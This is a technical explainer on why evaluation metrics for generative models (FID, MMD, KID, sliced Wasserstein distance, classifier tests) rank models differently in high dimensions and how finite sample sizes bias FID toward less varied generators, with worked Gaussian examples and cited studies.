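# Why evaluation metrics for generative models disagree in high dimensions, and how sample size changes their rankings

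## What do these metrics measure, and what does it mean for them to disagree?

A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and produces new ones that resemble them. To compare such models, researchers usually draw a batch of samples from each and compute an evaluation metric, a single number that measures how far the samples are from real data. For images, the standard choice is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) still calls it "arguably the most widely used evaluation metric". Other metrics use kernels, one-dimensional projections or trained classifiers. These metrics sometimes rank the same models differently, and a single metric can reverse its ranking when the evaluator draws more samples.

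### From images to one number

Models were traditionally graded by likelihood, the probability they assign to real examples held out of training. For many models, this can't be computed. A generative adversarial network (GAN), for instance, turns random noise into an image and trains against a second network that is itself trained to detect fakes, but it provides no way to calculate the probability of a given image. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced FID, adds that likelihood depends heavily on assumptions about noise in the data and that single samples can dominate it. Evaluators therefore treat the model, or generator, as a black box and compare its samples with a set of real ones, the reference data.

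Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because images with similar content can have very different pixel values. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of white dogs and black dogs. Evaluators therefore first pass every image through a pretrained neural network and keep the output of one layer, a list of numbers called the image's embedding. The usual network is Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, whose last pooling layer gives d = 2,048 numbers per image.

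After the embedding step, the n generated images and n real ones are two clouds of n points in 2,048-dimensional space, and the metric is a distance between the clouds. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this pipeline, which can use any network for the embedding and any distance between distributions for the metric. The embedding discards information, so two different collections of images can have identical embeddings, and no metric computed from those embeddings can distinguish them.

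### The metrics

Let P be the distribution of the generator's embeddings and Q the distribution of the reference data, with samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from P and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from Q.

The **Wasserstein-2 distance** is the least effort it takes to move one cloud onto the other:

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\|x-y\|^2,$$

where π runs over all ways of pairing points of P with points of Q. For two finite samples this means matching each $x_i$ with its own $y_j$ so that the average squared distance is as small as possible. Exact matching takes on the order of n³ steps. The statistics are worse: as Berthet and colleagues note, the estimate approaches its true value at a rate of only $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which for d = 2,048 is out of the question. FID and the sliced distance both exist to get around this.

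**FID** fits a Gaussian to each cloud and takes the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians, which has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here μ is a mean vector and Σ a covariance matrix. In one dimension the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Heusel and colleagues used only these two moments for practical reasons, and estimated the generator's moments from 50,000 images. With Inception features, each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The same formula works with any other embedding, and people then call the result a Fréchet distance.

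The **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two points are. It compares similarity within each cloud to similarity across them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

with x and x′ drawn independently from P, and y and y′ from Q. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that this equals the squared distance between the average kernel features of the two distributions. What counts as a feature depends on the kernel. The plain inner product $k(x,y)=x^\top y$ compares means and nothing else. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ gives an MMD of zero only when P and Q are identical, but it has a length scale σ, the bandwidth, and a value far too small or too large drives the MMD toward zero. A common default, the median heuristic, sets σ to the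 median distance between samples. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased estimator:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The condition i ≠ j matters because a point is always maximally similar to itself under a Gaussian kernel, so counting self-pairs would make each cloud look tighter than it is. Excluding them also means the estimate can be negative, even though the quantity it estimates is never negative.

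The **Kernel Inception Distance** (KID) is squared MMD on Inception features with the cubic kernel $k(x,y)=(x^\top y/d+1)^3$. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as an alternative to FID that needs no bandwidth and no Gaussian assumption. Because the kernel is cubic, KID compares skewness as well as mean and variance.

The **sliced Wasserstein distance** replaces one hard matching problem in d dimensions with many easy ones on a line. Pick a random direction u of length one, project both clouds onto it, sort the two lists of projections, and average the squared differences between entries of equal rank. Sorting solves the one-dimensional matching problem exactly. Then repeat for M directions and average:

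$$\widehat{SW}{}_2^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\mathrm{sort}(u_m^\top x)_j-\mathrm{sort}(u_m^\top y)_j\right|^2.$$

MIND, the metric Berthet and colleagues propose, is this quantity computed on Inception features and multiplied by 3d, a factor they chose to bring its values close to FID's.

The **classifier two-sample test** (C2ST) asks how well a trained classifier can tell the two clouds apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the samples by origin, shuffle them, set a part aside, train on the rest, and report the accuracy on the part set aside:

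$$\hat t=\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{predicted label}_i=\text{true label}_i\right].$$

An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect separation. If P and Q are equal, the accuracy has mean 0.5 and variance $1/(4n_{\text{test}})$, so with 1,000 held-out samples a result of 0.53 is about two standard deviations above chance. A score of 0.5 can also come from a poor classifier. Bischoff and colleagues built a case where the best possible accuracy was 0.65, but a network trained on too few samples scored 0.5.

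### Population value, bias and noise

A metric's population value is the value it would have with unlimited samples. An evaluator estimates it from n real and n generated samples. The bias is the difference between the average estimate at a given n and the population value, and the noise is how much the estimates vary from one draw of samples to the next.

The simplest metric that shows both is the squared distance between two sample means, which is the first term of FID. Suppose the d coordinates are independent, with variance $\sigma_P^2$ for the generator and $\sigma_Q^2$ for the reference data. Then

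$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x-\bar y\|^2=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\frac{d\,(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2)}{n}.$$

The last term is the bias. Each sample mean misses the true mean by a little in every coordinate, and squaring makes these errors positive, so they add up. For a perfect generator with d = 2,048, n = 1,000 and every variance equal to 1, the population value is 0, but the average estimate is 4.10, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In twenty runs, nearly every result would fall between 3.8 and 4.4, so the results would be consistent with each other but all far from the correct value of 0.

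The unbiased MMD estimator with the inner-product kernel estimates the same squared distance. It averages 0 here, as it should, but removing the bias did not reduce the noise, which is still 0.13.

Real images show the same split. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) compared real brain scans with the output of one fixed generator at sample sizes spanning a factor of twenty, with ten independent draws at each size. Average FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as n grew, while an unbiased MMD stayed between 0.0717 and 0.0750. At small n, however, FID varied less relative to its mean. With 100 samples, its standard deviation was 3.6% of its mean, compared with 6.7% for the MMD. Part of this difference arises because bias inflates FID's mean, which lowers the percentage.

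### Size, order and sensitivity

When people say that two metrics disagree, they may mean that the metrics give scores of different sizes, that they rank different generators first, or that one detects a difference more reliably than the other.

Differences in size between two metrics' scores mean very little, because the scores have no common unit. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, scored one generator at 68.4 by FID and at 0.073 by their MMD. Even the same formula changes scale with the embedding. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that Fréchet distances differ by orders of magnitude from one network to another, and they divide each distance by the score that real validation images get in the same embedding. Bischoff and colleagues likewise report the distance between two sets of real samples as a baseline. A baseline makes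 a score easier to interpret, but it does not make the score a measure of realism. Yang and colleagues point to many recent generators with an FID around or below 1.5, lower than the 1.68 that real validation images score, whose images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

Rankings have no units, so they can be compared across metrics. One of the disagreements that Bischoff and colleagues present looks milder when we compare rankings. They scored two generators of chest X-rays, a GAN and a version of Stable Diffusion. FID, MMD and the sliced distance suggested that the GAN's images were very close to real ones, while C2ST indicated a strong difference. But all four metrics ranked the GAN above Stable Diffusion, so their disagreement about how close its images were to real ones would not affect a choice between the two generators.

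A metric's sensitivity is how reliably it distinguishes generated samples from real ones, or a worse generator from a better one, at a given sample size n. Berthet and colleagues measure it with two error rates. The first is the probability that comparing two samples of real data gives a score at least as high as comparing real data with generated data. The second is the probability that the metric ranks several generators in the wrong order, which they tested using checkpoints from successive stages of one training run. Rescaling a metric changes neither rate, so metrics on different scales can be compared. High sensitivity is not always desirable, however. For example, C2ST can approach 1.0 on high-dimensional data because of differences too small for a viewer to notice.

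### Where disagreement comes from

Two metrics, or one metric at two sample sizes, can rank generators differently because their population values, bias or noise differ. All three differences can arise even with a metric as simple as the squared distance between means.

Generator A has the right variance, 1 in each of 2,048 coordinates, but its mean is off by a squared distance of 0.5. Generator C has the right mean but only half the right variance in each coordinate. The squared distance between means ranks C first, with 0 against 0.5. FID also compares spread, which adds $2{,}048\,(1-\sqrt{0.5})^2\approx 176$ to C's score and nothing to A's, so it ranks A first. These are population values, so more samples would not remove the disagreement, which arises because the two metrics measure different things.

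Nishankar and colleagues seem to have found a real instance. They scored a weak generator of brain scans and a generator of chest CT images against real brain scans. As one would expect, FID put the chest images further from the real scans than the weak generator's scans (319.9 against 173.4). A Gaussian-kernel MMD on embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, put the chest images nearer (0.664 against 0.737). The MMD estimator was unbiased and its 95% intervals did not overlap, so neither bias nor noise in the MMD explains the swap. Another unbiased MMD, on embeddings from a radiology network, kept the expected order, which suggests that the CLIP embedding caused the swap. However, the expected order is a judgement, and the weak generator also produced a different type of MRI scan from the reference data.

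Bias can reverse an order that the population values settle. Give generator B a squared mean error of 1, twice that of A, and a variance of 0.5. B is worse by distance between means, but its samples vary less, so its sample mean is more accurate and its bias is smaller. The average estimates are:

| | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 4.60 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
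| Generator B | 4.07 | 1.31 | 1.00 |

At n = 1,000, the worse generator scores better by about four times the noise in either score, so repeating the evaluation at that sample size would give the same wrong ranking. The ranking reverses at n = 2,048. FID can also rank generators in the wrong order, and Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case in which it still does so at 50,000 samples.

Noise can put generators in the wrong order even when the estimator is unbiased. If we score A and B with the unbiased estimator at n = 100, each against a fresh draw of reference data, their average scores are correct, at 0.5 and 1. But the noise is about 1.3 for A and 1.0 for B, so the worse generator scores better in nearly four draws out of ten. At n = 1,000, this happens in fewer than one draw in a hundred. Two metrics with the same population order can therefore disagree in a particular evaluation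 because one is noisier at the sample size used.

Repeating an evaluation at the same sample size n reveals noise but not bias, because every repeat has the same bias. Changing n reveals the bias. Published rankings often allow neither check. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes text generators scored with MAUVE, a metric that groups text embeddings into clusters and compares how generated and reference text are distributed across them. On one dataset, a model called Duo dropped from fourth place to eighth as n rose from 128 to 1,024. Small samples consistently inflated the scores, which is bias, but the models that changed places also had close scores, so noise may have caused some of the changes.

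## Would the metrics still disagree with unlimited samples?

The metrics would still disagree with unlimited samples, because real generators are imperfect and the metrics weight imperfections differently. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) cites two PixelCNN-type image models that had similar likelihoods, close to the best then known, although one produced much less realistic samples. With unlimited samples, all the metrics would give a perfect generator their best possible score, and many, such as MMD with a suitable kernel, would give that score to no other generator, as the same paper points out.

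### A mean error against a variance error

Increasing the dimension alone can reverse the ranking of two generators, even when every added coordinate is correct. Let the reference data follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, $N(0,I_d)$, so the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Generator A has the same squared mean error as before, 0.5, but now all of it is in the first coordinate. A new generator, B, has the correct means, but the standard deviation of its first coordinate is 2 instead of 1. The other d − 1 coordinates of both generators match the reference exactly.

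| Population value | Generator A | Generator B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, any d | 0.50 | 1.00 | A |
| Squared sliced distance × d, d = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | A |
| Squared sliced distance × d, d = 100 | 0.50 | 0.06 | B |
| Squared MMD, d = 1 | 0.0851 | 0.0867 | A |
| Squared MMD, d = 100 | 0.00135 | 0.00031 | B |
| Accuracy of the best classifier, any d | 0.638 | 0.661 | A |

**FID** is 0.5 for A, because the covariance terms cancel and only the squared mean error remains. For B, the means cancel. Both covariance matrices are diagonal, so the trace term is a sum of squared differences between standard deviations. Only the first coordinate contributes, which gives $(2-1)^2=1$. Correct coordinates add zero, however many there are. Because all three distributions are Gaussian, these values are also the exact squared Wasserstein-2 distances.

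**The sliced distance.** Take a random direction u of length one and call its first entry $u_1$. The squares of the d entries add up to 1, so $u_1^2$ is 1/d on average. Projected onto u, A is a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $\sqrt{0.5}\,u_1$. Its squared distance from the projected reference data is $0.5\,u_1^2$, which averages 0.5/d. The projection of B has the right mean and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+3u_1^2}$, which gives

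$$d\cdot SW_2^2(B)=d\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sqrt{1+3u_1^2}-1\right)^2\right]\approx\frac{6.75}{d}\quad\text{for large }d.$$

At d = 100, a typical direction has $u_1=0.1$. Along it, A's mean is off by 0.071 and B's standard deviation by only 0.015. The mean error shrinks in proportion to $u_1$, but the standard deviation error shrinks in proportion to $u_1^2$, and squaring both errors widens the gap. A random projection therefore shrinks a variance error in one coordinate much more than a mean shift in one. Multiplying both scores by d doesn't affect their order at a given d. After this multiplication, A's score stays at 0.5 as d grows, while B's falls from 1 at d = 1 to 0.52 at d = 6 and 0.48 at d = 7, where the order reverses. By d = 2,048, B's score is 0.003.

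Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*, give a general version of this split. The squared sliced distance is exactly the squared distance between the means, divided by d, plus the squared sliced distance between the two distributions after centring. In high dimensions, if the coordinates depend on each other only weakly, projections look nearly Gaussian, and the centred part is approximately

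$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_P}-\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_Q}\right)^2.$$

This expression depends only on the total variance, so which coordinates are too variable hardly affects the sliced distance. It affects FID a great deal. Generator B has a surplus variance of 3. If we spread that surplus evenly over 100 coordinates, FID and the rescaled sliced distance are both 0.022. Concentrating it in one coordinate raises FID to 1 but the sliced distance only to 0.062. (The approximation gives 0.022 in both cases, so it gives only the order of magnitude when the surplus is concentrated.) No fixed factor converts the sliced distance into the full Wasserstein distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), a textbook, states that the two distances agree on which sequences of distributions converge, but that their geometries are not equivalent in high dimensions.

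**MMD.** The table uses the kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/d)$, whose bandwidth is about half the median distance when d is large. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, worked out the population MMD for exactly these two kinds of error. The kernel is a product over coordinates, so we need only its average in one coordinate. If the difference z between two independent samples has mean δ and variance v there, then

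$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{-z^2/d}=\left(1+\tfrac{2v}{d}\right)^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\delta^2}{d+2v}\right).$$

Putting these averages into the definition of MMD gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A)=2\left(1+\tfrac4d\right)^{-d/2}\left(1-e^{-0.5/(d+4)}\right),$$

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(B)=\left(1+\tfrac4d\right)^{-(d-1)/2}\left[\left(1+\tfrac{16}{d}\right)^{-1/2}+\left(1+\tfrac4d\right)^{-1/2}-2\left(1+\tfrac{10}{d}\right)^{-1/2}\right].$$

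B's score falls so fast because the three terms in its bracket cancel to first order. In the first coordinate, the difference between two samples has variance 8 if both are B's, 2 if both are real, and 5 if there is one of each. Since 5 is halfway between 8 and 2, only a remainder of order 1/d² is left. A's terms don't cancel this way, so its score falls as 1/d. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) describes the same effect in terms of similarity. In high dimensions, a change of spread can push similarity above the pooled average within one cloud and below it within the other. MMD adds these two shifts, so they largely cancel.

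With this kernel, the order of A and B reverses between d = 3 and d = 4, partly because the bandwidth grows with d. If the bandwidth stayed at its value for d = 1, the order would never reverse, but both scores would shrink by a factor of √5 with each added coordinate, to around $10^{-36}$ at d = 100. Widening the kernel keeps the scores large enough to measure, but it also lets the order reverse. At the bandwidth the median heuristic would choose for d = 100, B's lead is even larger, with a score of 0.0001 against A's 0.0015.

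The best possible classifier compares how probable a sample is under the generator and under the reference data. Only the first coordinate affects this comparison, because the others have the same distribution in both, so the accuracy does not depend on d. Against A, the classifier puts its threshold halfway between the two means and is right 63.8% of the time. Against B, it labels a sample as generated when its first coordinate lies beyond ±1.36, where the two densities cross. That rule is right for 83% of the real samples and 50% of B's, or 66.1% overall. Lower accuracy means a better generator, so the classifier ranks A above B. At d = 100, FID does too, while the sliced distance and MMD rank B above A.

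### Disagreement among trained image models

Testing this on images is harder because nobody knows the distribution of real photographs. Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, got around this by drawing 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, a model that assigns an exact probability to every image. They trained two families of generators on 70,000 of these images, saving each generator after every five passes through the data. They could then estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between an image's probability under Image-GPT and its probability under the generator, and compare the resulting ranking of generators with the rankings from the usual metrics.

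KID and FID∞, a version of FID that extrapolates the score to unlimited samples, should both be nearly free of bias. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.81 between FID∞ and the KL divergence and 0.86 between FID∞ and KID. If there were no ties, about one in ten pairs of models changed order in the first comparison and one in fourteen in the second. Some of those pairs were probably so close that noise decided their order. The first comparison also mixes two causes, since the KL divergence compares the images themselves and FID∞ compares embeddings. KID and FID∞ use the same embedding, so that difference can't explain the swaps in the second comparison. The experiment is consistent with the Gaussian example, but it doesn't prove that population values caused every swap.

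### Errors that FID cannot detect

In the example with A and B, the metrics all register both errors but weight them differently. Some other errors have no effect on FID, because it depends only on the mean and covariance. A generator that matches both gets a perfect score of 0, whatever else is wrong with it.

Berthet and colleagues give a recipe for such a generator. Take the covariance matrix Σ of the data and find its eigenvectors $u_i$, the directions along which the data vary independently of each other in the sense of having no correlation, with variances $\lambda_i$. On each of these axes, place two points at equal distances from the mean, and give both the same probability:

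$$v_i^{\pm}=\mu\pm\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma}\;u_i,\qquad \pi_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma}.$$

The two points of each pair balance, so the mean is μ. The covariance is

$$\sum_i 2\pi_i\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\,u_iu_i^\top=\sum_i\lambda_i u_iu_i^\top=\Sigma,$$

so FID is exactly 0. In 2,048 dimensions, this generator can produce at most 4,096 different embeddings.

For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the recipe gives a generator that outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability. FID and the exact squared Wasserstein distance (0.40) both rank this generator above A and B. Squared MMD (0.129) ranks it below both, and a classifier can identify its output perfectly because a real sample is almost never exactly −1 or 1.

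KID can also miss differences between distributions. Chen notes that its population value is zero whenever all moments up to the third agree. The coin toss and the Gaussian are both symmetric, so their third moments match too, and KID between them is zero. The sliced distance and the Gaussian-kernel MMD are zero only for identical distributions, but as B shows, both may give a real error very little weight.

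FID uses only the mean and covariance of the embeddings, which would describe them completely if they were Gaussian. Betzalel and colleagues projected embeddings onto 1,000 random directions and tested each projection for normality. For ImageNet photographs, the average p-value was about $10^{-58}$ with Inception and 0.09 with CLIP. The Inception embeddings are therefore clearly not Gaussian, and they have structure that FID ignores. The p-value doesn't show how large the departure is, because with enough images even a slight one would produce a value that small.

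Berthet and colleagues then used their recipe for an attack on images. They started with 4,096 copies of a single picture, assigned each copy one of the points $v_i^{\pm}$ as a target, and adjusted its pixels to bring its embedding closer to that target. The changes were too small to see, so the researchers had to multiply them by 100 to show them. The batch still looked like one picture repeated 4,096 times, but FID had dropped to 11.2% of its starting value, MMD to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%.

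MIND's score fell the least, but it still dropped by more than two-thirds under an attack that targeted only the mean and covariance. An attack designed for MIND might lower it further. The percentages are also relative to the score of a batch of identical images, which must have been very bad, so they don't show that the altered batch would outrank a real generator. The attack exploits FID's reliance on two moments, but it also requires that invisible changes to an image can move its Inception embedding a long way, and that weakness affects every metric computed from the embedding.

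Chen produced images that looked like noise but had a better FID than real ones. Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until their Inception mean and covariance approached those of a reference sample from ImageNet. Their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real images held out from the reference sample. KID did not detect the noise either, since both of its estimates were within 0.0001 of zero.

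Much of the noise's lead over real images comes from the small sample. The population FID between real images and other real images is 0, so the 58.6 is entirely bias from estimating a 2,048-dimensional covariance with 512 images. Chen also fitted the noise to the same reference sample used to score it, so the noise could match chance features of that sample that held-out images could not. With unlimited samples, real images would score 0, and the noise could at best tie.

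A second experiment by Chen shows the part of the disagreement that more samples do not remove. Chen constructed a two-peaked distribution with the same mean and covariance as the Inception embeddings of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and drew fresh samples from it. At n = 2,000, FID was 24.5 for the two-peaked distribution and 24.3 for real data. At n = 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99, both approaching zero. But a test that Chen built from nearest-neighbour rankings and Gaussian kernels detected the difference between the distributions in all 20 trials at n = 2,000.

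Other ways of lowering FID exploit the embedding more than the formula. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) traces part of the problem to Inception's training as an ImageNet classifier. Matching the generated set's mix of predicted classes to the real set's lowers FID substantially without improving the images. *AdvFD* (2026) describes a single learned pattern that lowers FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to generated images, even though it produces visible high-frequency artifacts.

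However, training for a low FID doesn't always make images worse. Yang and colleagues trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance and reached an FID of 0.72 with a model that produces each image in one step. They report that this kind of training consistently improved visual quality. But when they trained on newer embeddings instead, some samples looked better despite a worse Inception FID.

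### Which error should count more?

A generator can leave out half of what it should produce, or it can add implausible images to an otherwise complete range, and it isn't obvious which is worse. Even the KL divergence has two versions that rank these failures differently. The version averaged over real data mainly penalizes omissions, while the version averaged over generated data mainly penalizes implausible output. Generator B, which is too varied, scores 0.32 on the first version and 0.81 on the second. A generator whose first coordinate has half the right standard deviation, and so varies too little, gets the same two scores in reverse.

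Chen found a similar trade-off in DiT-XL/2, an image generator with a setting called guidance, which controls how closely each image follows its class label. For one ImageNet class, FID was 121.0 at the lowest guidance and 121.3 at the highest. At the lowest, 41% of the generated images lay close to real ones in the embedding, and the generated images covered 73% of the real ones. At the highest, the figures were 77% and 11%. With only 500 images per setting, bias inflates both FIDs and the near-tie may be an accident, but the two sets clearly fail in opposite ways. Someone who needs a single convincing picture would choose the high setting, while someone who needs varied images to train another model would have good reason to choose the low one.

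Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, list compression, denoising and filling in missing parts of images among the uses of generative models. They conclude that a good result on one criterion does not imply a good result on another, and that evaluators should test a model directly on its intended task. With more samples, an evaluator of DiT-XL/2 could measure FID more exactly for each setting, but would still have to decide how much variety to give up for more realistic images.

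## Why does the FID of a finite sample favour some generators over others?

FID tends to favour generators whose samples vary less. An evaluator estimates a generator's mean and covariance from n images, and the errors in those estimates raise the average FID by about K/n, where K depends on the generator. K is larger when the samples have more variance, and larger still when that variance is spread over many directions. If the better of two generators has the larger K, it will score worse on average until n is large enough.

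### Why sampling errors do not cancel

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derive the K/n term with a Taylor expansion. Suppose a score is a smooth function G of some average I, but the evaluator only has an estimate I + ξ, whose error ξ has mean 0 and variance C/n. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,G(I+\xi)\approx G(I)+G'(I)\,\mathbb{E}\,\xi+\tfrac12 G''(I)\,\mathbb{E}\,\xi^2=G(I)+\frac{K}{n},\qquad K=\tfrac12\,C\,G''(I).$$

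FID is a function of the generator's mean and covariance, which are estimated from a finite sample. To see how errors in these estimates bias the score, consider a smooth function G of a single quantity I, estimated from N samples with an error ξ that has mean zero and variance C/N. When G(I + ξ) is expanded around I, positive and negative errors cancel on average in the first-order term, but the second-order term generally leaves a bias because ξ² is never negative. This bias is about K/N, where K = CG″(I)/2. FID has the same form, with the generator's mean and covariance in place of I. Both C and G″ vary from one generator to another, so K does too, and a finite sample favours generators with a smaller K because a lower FID is better.

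To find K for FID, we assume that the embeddings are Gaussian and that the evaluator knows the reference mean and covariance exactly. (Evaluators often reuse one stored set of reference statistics.) We start with a perfect generator whose embeddings have d independent coordinates, each with variance 1.

Errors in the sample mean add d/n to the score, by the same calculation as for the squared distance between means.

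The sample variance of a coordinate, $\hat\sigma^2$, is correct on average, but FID also uses its square root, $\hat\sigma$. Because the square root curve flattens as it rises, $\hat\sigma$ is too small on average, by about $1/(4n)$ when the true variance is 1. In one dimension, the spread term of FID is $\hat\sigma^2+1-2\hat\sigma$, so this error adds about $1/(2n)$ to FID for each coordinate.

Pairs of coordinates matter most. Two independent coordinates have a true correlation of 0, but any finite sample shows some small correlation r, and r² averages 1/n. The covariance matrix of the pair then has eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r instead of 1 and 1. The trace of its square root is

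$$\sqrt{1+r}+\sqrt{1-r}\approx 2-\frac{r^2}{4},$$

which is slightly too small. FID again subtracts it twice, so each pair adds r²/2, or 1/(2n) on average. With d = 2,048 there are about 2.1 million pairs, and the total is

$$\frac{K}{n}=\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{2n}+\frac{d(d-1)}{4n}=\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d(d+1)}{4n}\approx\frac{1{,}051{,}000}{n}.$$

At n = 10,000, the perfect generator scores 105.1 on average, although its true FID is 0. Accidental correlations between pairs of coordinates account for 99.7% of that score.

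Embeddings from a real network don't have the same variance in every direction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, expand FID for any two Gaussians. For a perfect generator whose covariance has eigenvalues $l_1,\dots,l_d$, their expansion gives a covariance bias of

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{l_i\,l_j\,(1+[i=j])}{l_i+l_j}$$

to leading order, where [i = j] is 1 when i equals j and 0 otherwise. The fraction $l_il_j/(l_i+l_j)$ is always less than the smaller of the two eigenvalues, so a pair of directions adds much only if both have sizeable variance. If a total variance T is spread evenly over r directions and the rest have none, the formula simplifies to T(r + 1)/(4n). Putting a total variance of 2,048 into 100 directions instead of 2,048 therefore cuts the covariance part of K from about 1.05 million to about 52,000.

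The formula also applies to an imperfect generator if the $l_i$ are the eigenvalues of $(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}$. When the two covariance matrices have the same axes, each $l_i$ is the product of the generator's and the reference's standard deviations along one axis. The FID of a generator with smaller standard deviations therefore has a smaller bias.

### A generator that is 1% too narrow

Take the perfect generator from above, a second generator whose standard deviations are all 1% too small, and a third whose standard deviations are all 1% too large. The last two have the same true FID, $2{,}048\times0.01^2\approx0.20$. To leading order, the average scores are:

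| | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 100,000 | unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect generator | 105.1 | 21.02 | 10.51 | 0 |
| 1% too narrow | 104.3 | 21.02 | 10.61 | 0.20 |
| 1% too wide | 106.4 | 21.44 | 10.82 | 0.20 |

The narrow generator scores better than the perfect one until n reaches about 51,000, because its K is smaller by about 10,500. At n = 10,000, the gap between their scores is more than 0.8 and the noise in each score is about 0.1, so nearly every repeat of the evaluation would give the same wrong order. The wide generator never gains from the bias, and at n = 10,000 it scores 2.1 points worse than the narrow one, although both are equally far from the reference data.

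The leading-order formula leaves out smaller terms. For identity covariance, the next one is $d^3/(32n^2)$, which adds about 2.7 to each of these scores at n = 10,000 but doesn't change their order.

In high dimensions the bias is usually far larger than the noise. Chen and colleagues prove that for Gaussian embeddings of bounded scale, the bias can reach order d²/n, while the variance is at most of order d/n + d²/n².

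### Two counterexamples and an impossibility proof

The same mechanism works in one dimension. Bińkowski and colleagues compare a perfect generator, N(0, 1), with one whose standard deviation is 1 − 1/n, and show that the second gets the lower average FID at every sample size n ≥ 2. With n = 10, their exact formula gives averages of 0.155 for the perfect generator and 0.140 for the other, whose true FID is 0.01. The effect is small here, since the noise is about ten times the gap and the wrong order holds only on average. The example also needs a different generator for each n, because a large enough sample restores the right order for any fixed standard deviation below 1.

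Their second example has 2,048 dimensions. They draw Gaussian vectors and set every negative entry to zero, because Inception embeddings are never negative, and they describe the result as a reasonably good fit to real embeddings. Before that step, the coordinates of the reference data are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The first generator has mean 0 instead of 1. The second has the right mean, but its coordinates are correlated and their variance is about 3.4.

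| | n = 50,000 | n = 100,000 | unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generator (wrong mean) | 1,133.7 | 1,128.0 | 1,123.0 |
| Second generator (too much variance) | 1,136.2 | 1,126.4 | 1,114.8 |

The second generator has the better true FID, but at n = 50,000 it scored worse in all 100 evaluations, and its lowest score was above the first generator's highest. At n = 100,000 it scored better in all 100. Interpolating in 1/n puts the reversal near n = 72,000. The second generator's bias is about twice the first's, as expected from its extra variance, and both biases roughly halve when n doubles. However, the true scores are over 1,100 and differ by less than 1%, so the example is better evidence that the ranking can be wrong at a standard sample size than that it usually is.

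Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no estimator can remove the bias completely. Their proof considers a generator that draws from one distribution with probability α and from another with probability 1 − α. For any estimator that uses n samples, the average result is a polynomial in α of degree at most n, because each sample contributes one factor of α or 1 − α. FID contains the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of a quadratic in α and not a polynomial, so the average can't equal FID for every α. Squared MMD avoids the problem because it is a quadratic in α, so two samples from the generator are enough for an unbiased estimate.

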